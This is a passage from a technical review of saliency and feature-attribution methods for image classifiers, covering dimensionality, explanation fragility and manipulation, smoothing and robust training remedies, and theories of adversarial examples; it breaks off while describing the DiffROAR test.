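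They confirmed the growth in trained networks by enlarging CIFAR-10 images from 32 to 256 pixels per side, copying each pixel into its neighbours. Accuracy stayed the same, but the sum of absolute derivatives grew in proportion to √d. They also found that during training, gradients shrank on the training images but grew on test images. This matters because users usually want to explain predictions for new images.

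Galloway, Golubeva and colleagues (2019), in *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability*, dispute that this growth is inevitable. They blame batch normalisation, a step in many networks that rescales a layer's values using the average and spread of the current batch of images, together with too little weight decay. They enlarged handwritten digits and measured a small network's accuracy when an attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.1:

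| Image width in pixels | Plain network | With batch normalisation | With weight decay instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 66.7% | 22.9% | – |
| 56 | 53.2% | 8.6% | 87.9% |
| 84 | 47.6% | 6.1% | 87.9% |

Batch normalisation made the network far more vulnerable, but accuracy under attack also fell with image size in the plain network, so batch normalisation can't be the only cause. Weight decay removed the effect of size, as Melamed and colleagues' result would predict, but lowered ordinary accuracy by about 1.3 points at the largest size. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that strong regularisation through adversarial training also removed the dependence on d, but accuracy began to fall at about the strength needed to do so. Vulnerability therefore grows with input dimension by default, but training can change this, at least on small images.

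### Perturbation methods need more samples

A gradient takes one backward pass regardless of the number of features, d, and occlusion takes one run of the classifier per feature. But an exact Shapley value depends on all 2ᵈ subsets of the features. That number is about a million for 20 features and has 603 digits for 2,000.

Sampling avoids an exponential number of evaluations, but the number of samples needed still grows with d. Suppose a classifier adds up d equal contributions. We can estimate a feature's contribution by taking random masks that each keep about half the features, then subtracting the average output without the feature from the average output with it. With n masks, the typical error is √(d/n) as a fraction of the contribution. Reducing the error to 10% takes 100 masks per feature, which is 2,000 masks for 20 features and about 15 million for a photograph with 150,528 input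 values.

For an exactly additive classifier with d input features, the regression in LIME and KernelSHAP needs only d + 1 suitable masks. In a real network, interactions between features act like noise, so the regression needs more. When there are fewer masks than features, as when LIME uses its default of 1,000 masks for 2,000 features, infinitely many sets of coefficients fit the results perfectly, and the ridge penalty determines which set the user sees.

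### When every altered copy is equally far away

Even with 60 superpixels, few of LIME's altered copies are close to the original, and fewer are close as the number of features grows. If each of d features is kept with probability 1/2, the share of features kept has a mean of 1/2 and a standard deviation of 1/(2√d), which is 0.11 for 20 features and 0.011 for 2,000.

With 20 features, about 95% of masks keep between 6 and 14 of them, and LIME's default kernel gives those masks weights from 0.19 to 0.81. The closest of 1,000 copies typically hides only about 3 features. With 2,000 features, 95% of masks keep between 956 and 1,044 of them and get nearly equal weights, from 0.47 to 0.54. Even the closest copy hides about 46% of the features, so a narrower kernel can't help much.

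LIME has the same problem on tabular data. Visani, Bagli and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical stability indices for LIME*, point out that it computes distances before it selects features, so every irrelevant feature affects them. In high dimensions, the distance from a point to its nearest neighbour approaches the distance to its farthest one. They ran LIME on a credit-scoring model with 100 features and found that it rated almost all of them as equally important. They advise reducing the number of features before training the model.

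KernelSHAP avoids this problem because it favours masks that are nearly empty or nearly full. With 2,000 features, about 64% of the masks it draws keep either at most 5% or at least 95% of the features. But it still needs at least about as many samples as features.

### What superpixels gain and lose

Selecting a few of a photograph's pixels before training would discard most of the picture, so LIME groups the pixels into superpixels instead. In the additive example with 1,000 masks, the typical error is about 24% of a feature's contribution for 60 superpixels, compared with about twelve times the contribution for individual pixel values.

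Grouping pixels into superpixels also makes random effects smaller relative to consistent ones. Each of the 60 superpixels contains about 2,500 values. If all of these values change equally and the effects are summed, a small effect that is consistent across values grows 2,500-fold, while independent random effects grow only about 50-fold. This is probably one reason why LIME's maps survive retraining better than raw gradients do.

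A superpixel score can't show what happens inside the region. If one half of a superpixel raises the logit by 5 and the other half lowers it by 5, the score is zero. Grouping can also make different classifiers look the same. If we treat the two thermometers as one feature and hide both readings at once, classifiers A, B and C all get a score of 1. That score is correct for each, but an engineer can't tell from it that two errors of 0.06 degrees are enough to change C's answer.

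## Can a tiny change to the input change the explanation but not the prediction?

A change as small as the one that flips thermometer classifier C's answer can instead change the explanation but not the prediction. For example, f(x) = max(x₁, x₂) outputs the larger of two inputs. At (1.00, 0.99), the output is 1.00 and the gradient is (1, 0), because only x₁ affects the output. At (1.00, 1.01), the output is 1.01 and the gradient is (0, 1). The output has risen by 1%, and all the credit has moved from x₁ to x₂.

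ReLU networks can contain many switches like this one, since max(x₁, x₂) equals x₂ + max(0, x₁ − x₂). Integrated Gradients with a baseline of (0, 0) has the same problem. Its scores jump from (1, 0) to (0, 1.01) because the straight line from the baseline to each input stays on one side of the switch. Shapley values, with hidden inputs set to zero, hardly change, going from (0.505, 0.495) to (0.50, 0.51), because they also include what each input would contribute alone.

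A smooth maximum, (1/β) · log(exp(βx₁) + exp(βx₂)), makes the gradient change gradually instead of switching abruptly, and a smaller β makes the change more gradual. With β = 10, the gradient moves only from about (0.525, 0.475) to (0.475, 0.525). But the smooth maximum outputs 1.064 at the first point instead of 1.00, so its gradient describes a slightly different function. Many remedies for unstable explanations make a similar trade-off between stability and faithfulness to the original function.

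### How far the maps move in image networks

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, tested 512 ImageNet photographs that SqueezeNet, a small image classifier, had labelled correctly. They altered each pixel value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, without changing the predicted label or much affecting the network's confidence. They compared the maps from the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT before and after the change.

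Random noise changed the details of the maps but had little effect on their overall shape. Randomly raising or lowering every pixel by 8 left fewer than 30% of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels in the top 1,000, on average, for all three methods. This is a strict measure, because 1,000 pixels are only about 2% of a photograph and a little reshuffling near the cut-off removes many of them.

Changes to the image chosen to disturb the map had a much larger effect on it. In a photograph of a trailer truck, the highlighted area moved from the truck to a cloud above it, while the predicted label stayed the same. Integrated Gradients was the hardest of the three methods to disturb, and small CIFAR-10 images were less affected than ImageNet photographs.

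Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues showed in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (2019) that the new map can be almost anything. They took pairs of ImageNet photographs and altered one, barely visibly, until its map closely resembled the other's, so that a photograph of a dog had the map of a photograph of a cat. This worked for all six methods they tried: the plain gradient, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, Guided Backpropagation, Layer-wise Relevance Propagation and Pattern Attribution, which weights the backward pass by learned patterns. In tests on a VGG-16 network with 100 photographs per method, every predicted class stayed the same and the outputs typically changed by about 0.001. They got comparable results on three other networks and on CIFAR-10.

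In their 2026 survey, Sarpong and Commey still list this kind of manipulation as a well-documented failure. But these manipulations are worst cases. Camera noise is more like the random alterations, so manipulation matters mainly when someone has a reason to mislead the person reading the map.

### Why curvature limits the change

Dombrowski and colleagues trace the problem to the shape of the set of inputs that share one output. For the maximum of two numbers, the inputs with an output of 1 form a right-angled corner, with a vertical line up to (1, 1) and a horizontal line leading left from there. The gradient is at right angles to this set, so it points sideways on the vertical line and upwards on the horizontal one. Moving from (1, 0.99) to (0.99, 1) goes round the corner, so the gradient turns by 90 degrees while the output stays at 1.

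Rounding the corner limits how fast the gradient can turn. The theorem covers networks that use softplus, (1/β) · log(1 + exp(βz)), a smooth version of ReLU that approaches it as β grows. For two nearby inputs p and q with the same output,

‖n(p) − n(q)‖ ≤ κ · D(p, q) ≤ βC · D(p, q)

Here n is the gradient scaled to length 1, κ is the largest curvature of the equal-output surface near the two inputs, D is the distance between them along that surface, and C depends on the network's weights.

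The smooth maximum is a good check on the bound. With β = 10, the largest curvature is 10/√2, or about 7.1, and the inputs (1, 0.99) and (0.99, 1) are 0.014 apart. Multiplying these gives a bound of 0.10, and the actual change is also 0.10 to two decimal places. With β = 1,000 the bound is 10, which is uninformative because two vectors of length 1 can differ by at most 2. For ReLU itself, β is infinite and there is no bound.

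Two nearly identical images can also be far apart when distance is measured along the surface, so the theorem allows them to have very different explanations even when the curvature is moderate. The theorem covers only the gradient, but Dombrowski and colleagues expect similar results for methods that pass relevance backwards through the network.

Large weights also raise the limit on how much the gradient can change. For a single-unit network, f(x) = H(w·x), *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* proves that the gradient changes by at most the largest value of |H″| times ‖w‖² times the distance between the inputs, so doubling the weights quadruples the limit. But the gradient of a single unit is always a multiple of w, so a small change to the input can make the whole map stronger or fainter but can't move credit from one pixel to another. Credit can move only in a network where different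 inputs matter most in different regions, as in the maximum.

The same gap weakens an argument by Ghorbani and colleagues for blaming input dimension. They show that for a single unit, the largest relative change in each score grows with the sum of the absolute weights, which is larger with more inputs. But every score changes by the same proportion, and their comparison rescales each map to a total of 1, which would cancel the change. Their CIFAR-10 result fits the idea that dimension matters, but they used a different network for those images.

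### A stability measure for any method

Max-sensitivity records the largest change in an explanation within a given distance of the input. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, divide each change by the distance moved:

L(x) = max ‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖ / ‖x − y‖, over all y close to x

When the input moves from (1.00, 0.99) to (1.00, 1.01), the change in the explanation divided by the change in the input is 1.41 / 0.02, or about 71, for the gradient of the maximum. For the smooth maximum with β = 10, it is about 3.5. No single value of this ratio is right for every purpose, so the researchers used it only to compare methods. For categorical data, where tiny changes make no sense, they compared each example with its real neighbours in the test set.

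On a simple two-dimensional problem, LIME and SHAP gave stable explanations of a linear classifier, but their explanations of a small neural network varied considerably between neighbouring points, and the two methods often contradicted each other.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola added faint noise to images of handwritten digits. The predicted probability barely changed, but the explanations from LIME and occlusion sometimes changed greatly. For each of 100 digits, they then searched for the nearby input that changed the explanation most. Every method was substantially affected, LIME most of all. They attribute this to LIME's use of superpixels, because a slight change to the input can add or remove a whole region. They were able to study only a few ImageNet photographs. In one, a ResNet gave "bull mastiff" a probability of 0.7308 before the change and 0.7307 after it, but the gradient maps looked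 very different.

They concluded that perturbation-based methods are generally less stable than gradient-based ones. The search allowed only 40 trials for LIME and SHAP and 200 for the other methods, so it may have missed worse cases for those two. But LIME's scores already vary between runs on the same input, and dividing that variation by a very small distance makes it look large. Exact Shapley values were far steadier than the gradient when compared by the maximum, so the ranking also depends on the details.

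### Does the instability belong to the method or the network?

Ghorbani and colleagues point out that their results don't mean the methods are broken. The gradient correctly gives the network's slope at both inputs, and the two maps differ because the slopes differ. A faithful explanation has to change when the model's behaviour does. In the case of the maximum, an explanation that stayed the same while the output switched from following x₁ to following x₂ would be wrong about the local slope at one of the two points.

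Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola argue that what an explanation should show depends on its use. An engineer tracing a fault needs to see every influence on the output, including an erratic response to background noise. Someone using the model to learn about its subject, such as a disease, needs to know which features matter consistently across similar inputs.

Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, tried to separate the two sources of instability in a paper from December 2025. They object that many tests treat inputs as similar because they look similar, even when the network treats them differently. In one example, noise of at most 0.05 per pixel value made the network misclassify about half of the noisy copies of an image, and noise of 0.06 made it misclassify 85%. Comparing explanations across those copies mixes up explanations of different predictions. (Ghorbani and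 colleagues and Dombrowski and colleagues avoided this by keeping the prediction fixed.)

Their measure therefore counts inputs as similar only if both their pixels and their logits are close. For each image, they train a generative network to produce lookalikes that get the same label and a similar logit, then average the distance between the attributions of the original and the lookalikes. They tested this on digits, CIFAR-10 and chest X-rays, with one well-trained and one poorly trained network for each. An older sensitivity measure ranked the explanation methods differently for the two networks. On the X-rays, it ranked Guided Backpropagation third for the well-trained network and last for the poorly trained one. The new measure ranked the methods in the same order for both networks.

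A consistent order is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that the measure isolates the effect of the explanation method. The maximum of two numbers is the same at (1, 0.99) and (0.99, 1), so the new measure would count these points as similar and the change in gradient as a fault of the method, even though the function responds to the first number at one point and the second at the other. Two images can likewise get the same logit for different reasons. The measure's threshold for similar outputs is also loose. In the published examples the logit could differ by up to 5, which changes the odds of the predicted class by a factor of about 150 if the other logits stay the same.

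A better way to find the source of the instability is to check each explanation against the model's behavior at the input it explains. If both maps correctly predict how the output responds to small changes, the instability comes from the network, and if either map doesn't, it comes from the explanation method.

### Smoothing only the explanation

One remedy is to smooth the calculation of the map. Dombrowski and colleagues replaced ReLU with softplus when computing the explanation, but kept the original network for the predictions. With softplus's parameter β around 1, this largely recovered the original map of a manipulated photograph. The smoothed maps were also much harder to manipulate with alterations designed to account for the smoothing.

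SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, gave similar protection but needed 10 to 50 times as many passes through the network. Dombrowski and colleagues proved that the two remedies are the same for a network with a single ReLU if the noise follows a particular bell-shaped distribution. In deeper networks, they only observed that the two produced similar maps.

*Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves a limit on how much an explanation can change between two inputs, for SmoothGrad and for a version of LIME that uses continuous noise. If the gradient's length is at most G and the noise has standard deviation σ, the explanation changes by at most G/(2σ) times the distance between the inputs. For the maximum function, G is 1, so with σ = 0.1 the limit is 5 per unit of distance, while the actual rate is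 about 4.

The constant doesn't depend on the input dimension, but the length of an invisible change does. Changing all 150,528 values of a photograph by 8 brightness levels out of 255 moves it a distance of about 12. With σ = 0.15, the theorem then limits the difference between the two averaged gradients to about 40G, but they can't differ by more than 2G anyway. For a photograph of this size, the theorem gives a useful limit only if the average change per value is below about 0.4 of a brightness level.

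Smoothing can also make an explanation less faithful to the original network. For example, the maximum of x₁ and x₂ at (1, 0.5) has gradient (1, 0), because a small change to x₂ has no effect. The smooth maximum with β = 1 has gradient (0.62, 0.38), which gives x₂ some of the credit. The evidence from trained networks is mixed. Muzellec and colleagues found that SmoothGrad had a slightly better removal score than the plain gradient. Kiourti and colleagues found that it was the second most stable method they compared but the least faithful. They measured faithfulness by whether the scores of random sets of pixels matched the drop in the logit after removing those pixels. Integrated Gradients and gradient times input were less stable but more faithful.

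### Training a smoother network

Other remedies change the network itself, so that the explanation and the predictions come from the same function. In May 2026, Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, compared several of them on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. They measured how far the direction of a gradient map could turn under a small worst-case change, with a penalty for any change in the output. The scale runs from 0 (no turn) to about 2 (a complete reversal), and lower is better. These are average results for a ResNet-50 and for ViT-B/16, a vision transformer:

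| Remedy | ResNet-50 accuracy | ResNet-50 sensitivity | ViT-B/16 accuracy | ViT-B/16 sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 0.61 | 67% | 0.11 |
| Smooth activations, after training | 10% | 0.00 | 59% | 0.06 |
| Smooth activations, during training | 75% | 0.10 | 63% | 0.07 |
| Penalty on the input gradient | 84% | 0.11 | 74% | 0.08 |
| Adversarial training | 78% | 0.21 | 68% | 0.08 |
| Large learning rate | 83% | 0.10 | 73% | 0.07 |

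Smoothing the ResNet-50's activations after training reduced its accuracy to chance. Its maps were perfectly stable, but the network could no longer classify. This also counts against smoothing only the explanation, because the smoothed map is the gradient of a network that may no longer classify anything. The severity depends on β, and gentler smoothing would do less damage.

The penalty, a common way to control curvature, discourages steep slopes by adding the squared length of the gradient to the training loss. It gave the best accuracy, but training took about four times as long.

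The large learning rate added almost no computing time. It makes training adjust the network's weights in large steps, which tend to bounce out of narrow valleys in the loss and settle in flat regions, where the loss changes gently as the weights change. Stable explanations need flatness in the inputs, but the two are connected because each unit multiplies weights by inputs, so a network that tolerates small changes to its weights tends to tolerate small changes to its inputs. Mehrpanah and colleagues prove that larger steps lead to lower input curvature on average, assuming that training is close to convergence and that a certain ratio of signal to sensitivity across the layers doesn't fall as the steps grow.

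The larger steps also raised accuracy by six points on both networks, which suggests the untreated networks were poorly tuned. A well-tuned network might have less to gain. The networks were trained from scratch on a small dataset, and Mehrpanah and colleagues leave full ImageNet and pretrained transformers to future work. The benefit often didn't extend to maps from a transformer's attention weights. Mehrpanah and colleagues attribute this to softmax, the step that makes attention weights add up to 1. Removing softmax restored the benefit with some activation functions, but the changed network can't reuse pretrained weights.

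How much a remedy helps can also depend on the stability measure. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* blurs a network's internal feature maps during adversarial training. On three image datasets, the resulting gradient maps were more stable under random noise than an ordinary network's. But on a measure that divides the change in the map by the change in the logits, the ordinary network did better on all three datasets. Adding the blur to adversarial training narrowed this gap but did not close it. On Imagenette, accuracy was 96.3% with ordinary training, 70.8% with adversarial training and 66.6% with the blur added.

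### Certified stability

Xue, Alur and Wong (2023), in *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing*, prove a guarantee for a different kind of stability. They turn an attribution into a set of selected features, such as the top 25% of a photograph's patches, and call the attribution stable if revealing more of the photograph doesn't change the prediction. In one example, a vision transformer classified the selected patches as "goldfish", but the prediction changed to "axolotl" when one more patch was added.

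To get a guarantee, they replace the classifier with its average output over many randomly masked copies of the input, each of which keeps any given feature with probability λ. Revealing one more feature can affect only the fraction λ of copies that keep it, so no class probability can change by more than λ. If the top class leads the runner-up by a gap g, the prediction is therefore safe for up to

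r = g / (2λ)

additional features. With a lead of 0.6 and λ = 1/8, r is 2.4, so the prediction survives any two extra patches. Since the lead can't exceed 1, λ must be at most 1/2 to guarantee even a single patch.

Stronger guarantees require a smaller λ, and the model must then classify photographs that are mostly blank. Accuracy fell as λ decreased, and it fell more for a ResNet50 than for a vision transformer or the language model RoBERTa. Xue and colleagues divided photographs into 64 patches to make the method practical. A direct search for changes that would break the prediction often found none until it had covered up to half the image, so the guarantees are much more conservative than necessary.

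The formula holds for any selection of features, including a random one, and selecting the whole photograph is trivially stable. A certificate therefore shows that the selected features are enough for the smoothed classifier to make its prediction, even when a few others are added. It doesn't show that the original classifier relied on those features, or that the same ones would be selected for a slightly noisier photograph.

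Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, replace the guarantee with a probability. Their method estimates how likely the prediction is to stay the same when random features are added, and it works with any classifier and attribution method. They found that mild smoothing gave a better balance between accuracy and stability than the heavy smoothing that earlier certificates needed. By a standard statistical bound, about 150 random trials are enough to estimate this probability to within 0.1 with 90% confidence, regardless of the number of features. But the estimate can miss rare failures. If 48 patches are hidden and only one of them would change the prediction from goldfish to axolotl if revealed, revealing a random patch leaves the prediction unchanged 98% of the time.

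## What do adversarial examples reveal about explanations?

Ordinary adversarial examples change the label, unlike the manipulated photographs in the previous section, which kept their labels while their maps changed. A common way to find an adversarial example starts by computing the gradient, which is also what a plain saliency map displays. A noisy map and a nearby adversarial example can therefore have the same cause.

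### The gradient is also the direction of attack

For a small change δ to the input, f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + ∇f(x) · δ. If an attacker may move the input by a total distance of at most ε, the output falls fastest when δ points directly against the gradient, and it falls by about ε times the gradient's length. If the attacker may instead change every pixel by at most ε, the best attack moves each pixel by the full ε in whichever direction lowers the output. The output then falls by about

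ε · Σᵢ |∂f/∂xᵢ|

Thermometer classifier C has gradient (10, −9), so changing both inputs by 0.06 can shift its score by 0.06 × 19 = 1.14, which was enough to flip its answer. The same attack lowers classifier A's score by only 0.06. C's attribution looks absurd, but it lists the weights that the attack uses.

With several classes, the match is less exact. The answer changes when another class's logit overtakes the predicted one, so an attacker usually follows the gradient of the training loss or of the gap between two logits, while a saliency map usually shows the gradient of a single logit. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) show in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* that anyone who controls the network can give a logit almost any gradient map without changing the network's predictions. Softmax, which turns logits into probabilities, depends only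 on the differences between logits, so adding the same function to every logit changes no probability. Suppose the logit for "warm" is x₁ and the logit for "cold" is 0. Adding 5x₂ to both changes the gradient of the "warm" logit from (1, 0) to (1, 5) but leaves every probability as it was. Explaining the gap between two logits avoids this problem, because the added function cancels.

### Gradients that point away from the data

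Ordinary networks have steep slopes in directions that mean nothing to people. *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel, 2021) treats these slopes as a by-product of training. Suppose all real images lie on a horizontal sheet inside a cube, with cats and bowls of guacamole scattered across it. Shamir and colleagues argue that training produces a decision boundary that lies almost flat against the sheet, dipping slightly below the cats and rising slightly above the guacamole, instead of forming vertical walls between the two classes.

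According to their account, this happens in two phases. The boundary first moves close to the sheet, usually quickly, and then slowly develops shallow dimples that put each training image on the correct side. If the classifier's output changes steeply at right angles to the sheet, the boundary needs to bend only a little in the second phase. That steepness also puts an adversarial example just above or below every image. The change needed to reach the adversarial example looks like noise because it is almost at right angles to the direction that would turn a picture of a cat into a picture of guacamole.

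In simulations with two or three input dimensions, the boundary visibly behaved this way. For real images, Shamir and colleagues estimated the tangent space with an autoencoder and split each adversarial change into a part within that space and a part outside it:

| Dataset | Share of the change's length in the tangent space | Same share for a random vector | Share of the attack's effect from the tangent part | Distance needed if the attack stays in the tangent space |
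|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.27 | 0.14 | 8% | 3.6 times as far |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 4% | 6.2 times as far |
| ImageNet | 0.18 | 0.15 | 2% | 5.7 times as far |

The last two columns add less evidence than they seem to. If a network is roughly linear near the image and a share t of its gradient lies in the tangent space, the tangent part should produce t² of the effect, and an attack confined to the tangent space should need 1/t times the distance. For CIFAR-10, these predictions are 3% and 5.6 times, close to the measured values. The table therefore rests mainly on one measurement per dataset. The attack was further from the tangent space than a random vector only for CIFAR-10. Most of the gradient points off the manifold, but almost any direction in a space this large would too, so the measurements are weaker evidence that training actively builds the steep slopes.

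The small tangent part looked meaningful for the simpler datasets. It blackened the strokes that close the loops of an 8 to change the digit into a 2, and it turned the grass blue to change an aeroplane into a ship.

If this account is right, a noisy gradient map accurately shows slopes that don't help the network distinguish real photographs. Researchers can ignore these slopes with little loss when studying how the network classifies real photographs, but they need them to understand what could make it fail.

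### Patterns that people cannot see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) interpret the noise differently in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They define a feature as any function of the input, and call it useful if it correlates with the label. A useful feature is robust if it still correlates with the label after the worst small change an attacker can make to the input. Ordinary training rewards a network for using anything that predicts the label, including patterns that people can't perceive and that small changes can reverse.

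*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras et al., 2018) gives an example of what such a pattern could look like. The label is +1 or −1, and the first input feature equals the label 95% of the time. Each of another 10,000 features equals 0.04 times the label plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1, so each alone predicts the label barely better than a coin flip. Averaging these features reduces the noise to 0.01, so the sign of the average matches the label more than 99.9% of the time. An attacker who shifts each of them by 0.08 against the label, far less than its noise, makes the sign of the average wrong just as often.

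The gradient of this averaging classifier is the same tiny number for each of the 10,000 weak features and zero for the first feature. Its saliency map would be uniformly grey, and a person would probably call it useless even though it describes the classifier exactly.

To find out whether real images contain such patterns, Ilyas and colleagues took each training photograph, chose another class for it, and altered it slightly until an ordinary network assigned it that class. They then gave the photograph the wrong label, so that a picture of a dog, still obviously a dog to a person, might carry the label "cat". A new network trained only on these photographs went on to classify ordinary test photographs, with their true labels:

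| Training labels | CIFAR-10 | Reduced version of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels, unaltered images | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Wrong class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Wrong class fixed by the true class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing on CIFAR-10 gives 10% accuracy. The last row is the strongest evidence because when every dog is labelled "cat", the visible features teach the network the wrong answer, so its success on ordinary photographs must come from the invisible alterations. With randomly chosen classes, there can be a little visible evidence for the new label, but it accounts for only a small part of the accuracy. The online journal *Distill* published comments and rebuttals by several research groups, and according to *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), even initially sceptical critics replicated the findings and largely extended them.

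Shamir and colleagues explain this experiment differently. The alterations push every cat down through the boundary and every bowl of guacamole up, so a second network that fits its boundary to the shifted images ends up with nearly the same boundary as the first. They present this as an alternative that need not contradict the other account. Their explanation is less convincing for transfer, the tendency of adversarial examples made for one network to fool others, and they list it as their main open problem. Ilyas and colleagues can explain transfer, because networks trained on similar data would pick up the same faint patterns. Of the five architectures they tested, those that learned most from the mislabelled photographs were also fooled most often by the attacks.

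The two accounts also conflict less than their vocabulary suggests. Shamir and colleagues' measurements use an autoencoder that compresses a CIFAR-10 image into 128 numbers and so discards faint variation. A faint pattern that predicts the label therefore counts as "off-manifold" even though real images contain it. The mislabelling experiment shows that some such patterns exist, but doesn't measure how much of a typical gradient comes from them. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that some adversarial examples don't exploit useful patterns. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) argues for a third cause, superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions.

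If the noise in a map reflects useful patterns, smoothing or filtering the map hides evidence that the network uses. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that as long as networks rely on these patterns, no explanation can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the network. This holds for a map meant to show which pixels matter and why, but it is a little too strong for coarse explanations, which can correctly mark a region without showing which pattern inside it matters.

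### Why robust networks have cleaner gradients

Tsipras and colleagues found that gradient maps from adversarially trained networks match what people see in an image far better than those from ordinary networks. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, found a related effect in networks made robust by randomised smoothing, which averages a classifier's output over noisy copies of the input. When they adjusted an image's pixels to raise the score of a class, the image came to resemble that class. With an ordinary network, the same procedure usually gives a grainy version of the original image.

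Part of the link is geometric. *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability* (Etmann et al., 2019) relates robustness to the alignment between the gradient and the input, and justifies the relation for linear classifiers. For f(x) = w · x, the distance from x to the decision boundary is |w · x| / ‖w‖, which is the length of x times the absolute cosine of the angle between x and the gradient. A linear classifier can therefore be hard to attack at x only if its gradient points roughly along x. At (1, 1), thermometer classifier A has a cosine of 0.71 and a distance of 1, while C has a cosine of 0.05 and a distance of 0.07.

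The two accounts of adversarial examples explain the improvement differently. Ilyas and colleagues argue that adversarial training makes the network learn something other than fragile patterns. Shamir and colleagues argue that it mostly deepens the dimples. The boundary stays roughly where it was, but the slope off the manifold becomes gentler, so the part of the gradient along the manifold stands out more.

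Srinivas and Fleuret treat exp(f_y(x)), divided by a constant, as the probability density of images x within class y. The gradient of the logit is then the gradient of the log density, the direction in which an image becomes more typical of class y. They hypothesise that gradients look structured when this implicit density resembles the true distribution of images, and report experiments that support the idea. However, anything that raises the density of every class equally affects the map but cancels out in the prediction, so an attractive map may show what images look like but little about how the network tells classes apart.

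Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, put the manifold at the centre. They call a network off-manifold robust if random noise pointing off the manifold changes its output much less than random noise in general. For very small noise u, with u_off the part of u outside the tangent space, they prove that

E[(f(x + u_off) − f(x))²] / E[(f(x + u) − f(x))²] = ‖∇f_off‖² / ‖∇f‖²

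where ∇f_off is the part of the gradient outside the tangent space. The reason is that small noise of size σ changes the output by ∇f · u, whose average square is σ²‖∇f‖². So a network is off-manifold robust exactly when its gradient lies mostly in the tangent space. For classifier C the ratio is 0.997, and for A it is 0.5. The theorem restates one property as another, and it leaves open why training would produce either.

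They suggest a reason. A penalty on the gradient's length treats all directions alike, but the training loss depends only on real images. Shrinking the gradient along the manifold makes the network worse at classifying them, while shrinking it off the manifold costs nothing, so the off-manifold part goes first. They tested this on CIFAR-10 with several kinds of robust training at increasing strength, and found three regimes:

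- Weak robustness: the network is accurate but more sensitive to noise off the manifold than along it, and its gradients look noisy.
- Bayes-aligned robustness: sensitivity off the manifold has dropped, while sensitivity along the manifold and accuracy have barely changed. (A Bayes-optimal classifier is the best possible one given the true distribution of images.)
- Excessive robustness: sensitivity along the manifold drops too, and accuracy falls steeply.

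The ideal classifier's gradients can't be computed, so the researchers used the gradients of a diffusion model, a type of image generator, as a stand-in. The networks' gradients resembled these most at intermediate strengths of robust training, so stronger robust training doesn't always give better maps. The evidence for the mechanism is experimental, and the researchers don't prove that robust training must lead to it.

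They also prove that an ideal classifier's gradient is zero on any part of the image that is independent of the label. For example, if the background is unrelated to whether a picture shows a cat or a dog, the gradient there is zero. But in a large, varied collection of photographs, nearly everything correlates with some class, so even an ideal classifier's gradient may spread over the whole picture.

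### Why the maps become sparse

Adversarially trained networks also tend to have sparse maps, with most scores close to zero. Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2020) explain why for linear classifiers in *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*. If an attacker can change each feature by up to ε, the worst attack lowers the classifier's margin (the amount by which it favours the correct label) by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. Training against this attack shrinks, on average, the weights of features whose association with the label is weaker than ε.

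In the example with 10,000 weak features, each has an average of 0.04 in the label's direction, so training against changes of 0.08 drives their weights towards zero. The classifier is left relying on the first feature, whose average is 0.9. The map changes from uniform grey to one bright feature. Accuracy without an attack falls from above 99.9% to 95%, and an attack does not lower it further.

Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, extended this reasoning to ReLU networks with one hidden layer and two classes. They let the amount of data and the number of neurons grow while the attack size and the weight decay shrink together at suitable rates. The trained networks then approach a classifier that is as accurate as possible and, among those, minimises

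∫ Σᵢ |∂f/∂xᵢ| dμ + α · (complexity of f)

where μ is the distribution of the data, α is the limiting ratio of weight decay to attack size, and the complexity term measures how large the weights must be to represent f. The first term is the average sum of absolute gradient entries, the same sum that measures the damage from a per-pixel attack. It favours sparse gradients because, among gradients of equal length, it is smallest when a single entry is non-zero. For example, (5, 0) and (3, 4) both have length 5, but their sums are 5 and 7.

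The theorem does not cover deep networks, and its objective matches standard adversarial training only for certain loss functions. Experiments suggest the effect is broader. In a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet50 on ImageNet, the sum of absolute gradient entries fell and sparsity rose as the per-pixel attacks used in training grew stronger. Neither training against attacks limited in total distance nor increasing weight decay made the maps sparser. Sparsity therefore depends on the attacks used in training, and a sparse map isn't in itself a sign that the network relies on few features of the scene.

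### Gradients that mark the wrong half of the picture

People usually read a gradient map on the assumption that pixels with larger gradients matter more to the prediction. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, tested that assumption with a variant of ROAR, the remove-and-retrain test. Their measure, DiffROAR, works as follows:

1. Rank every image's pixels by the size of the gradient.
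2. Make one dataset that keeps only the top k% of pixels in each image, and another that keeps only the bottom k%. Set all other pixels to zero.
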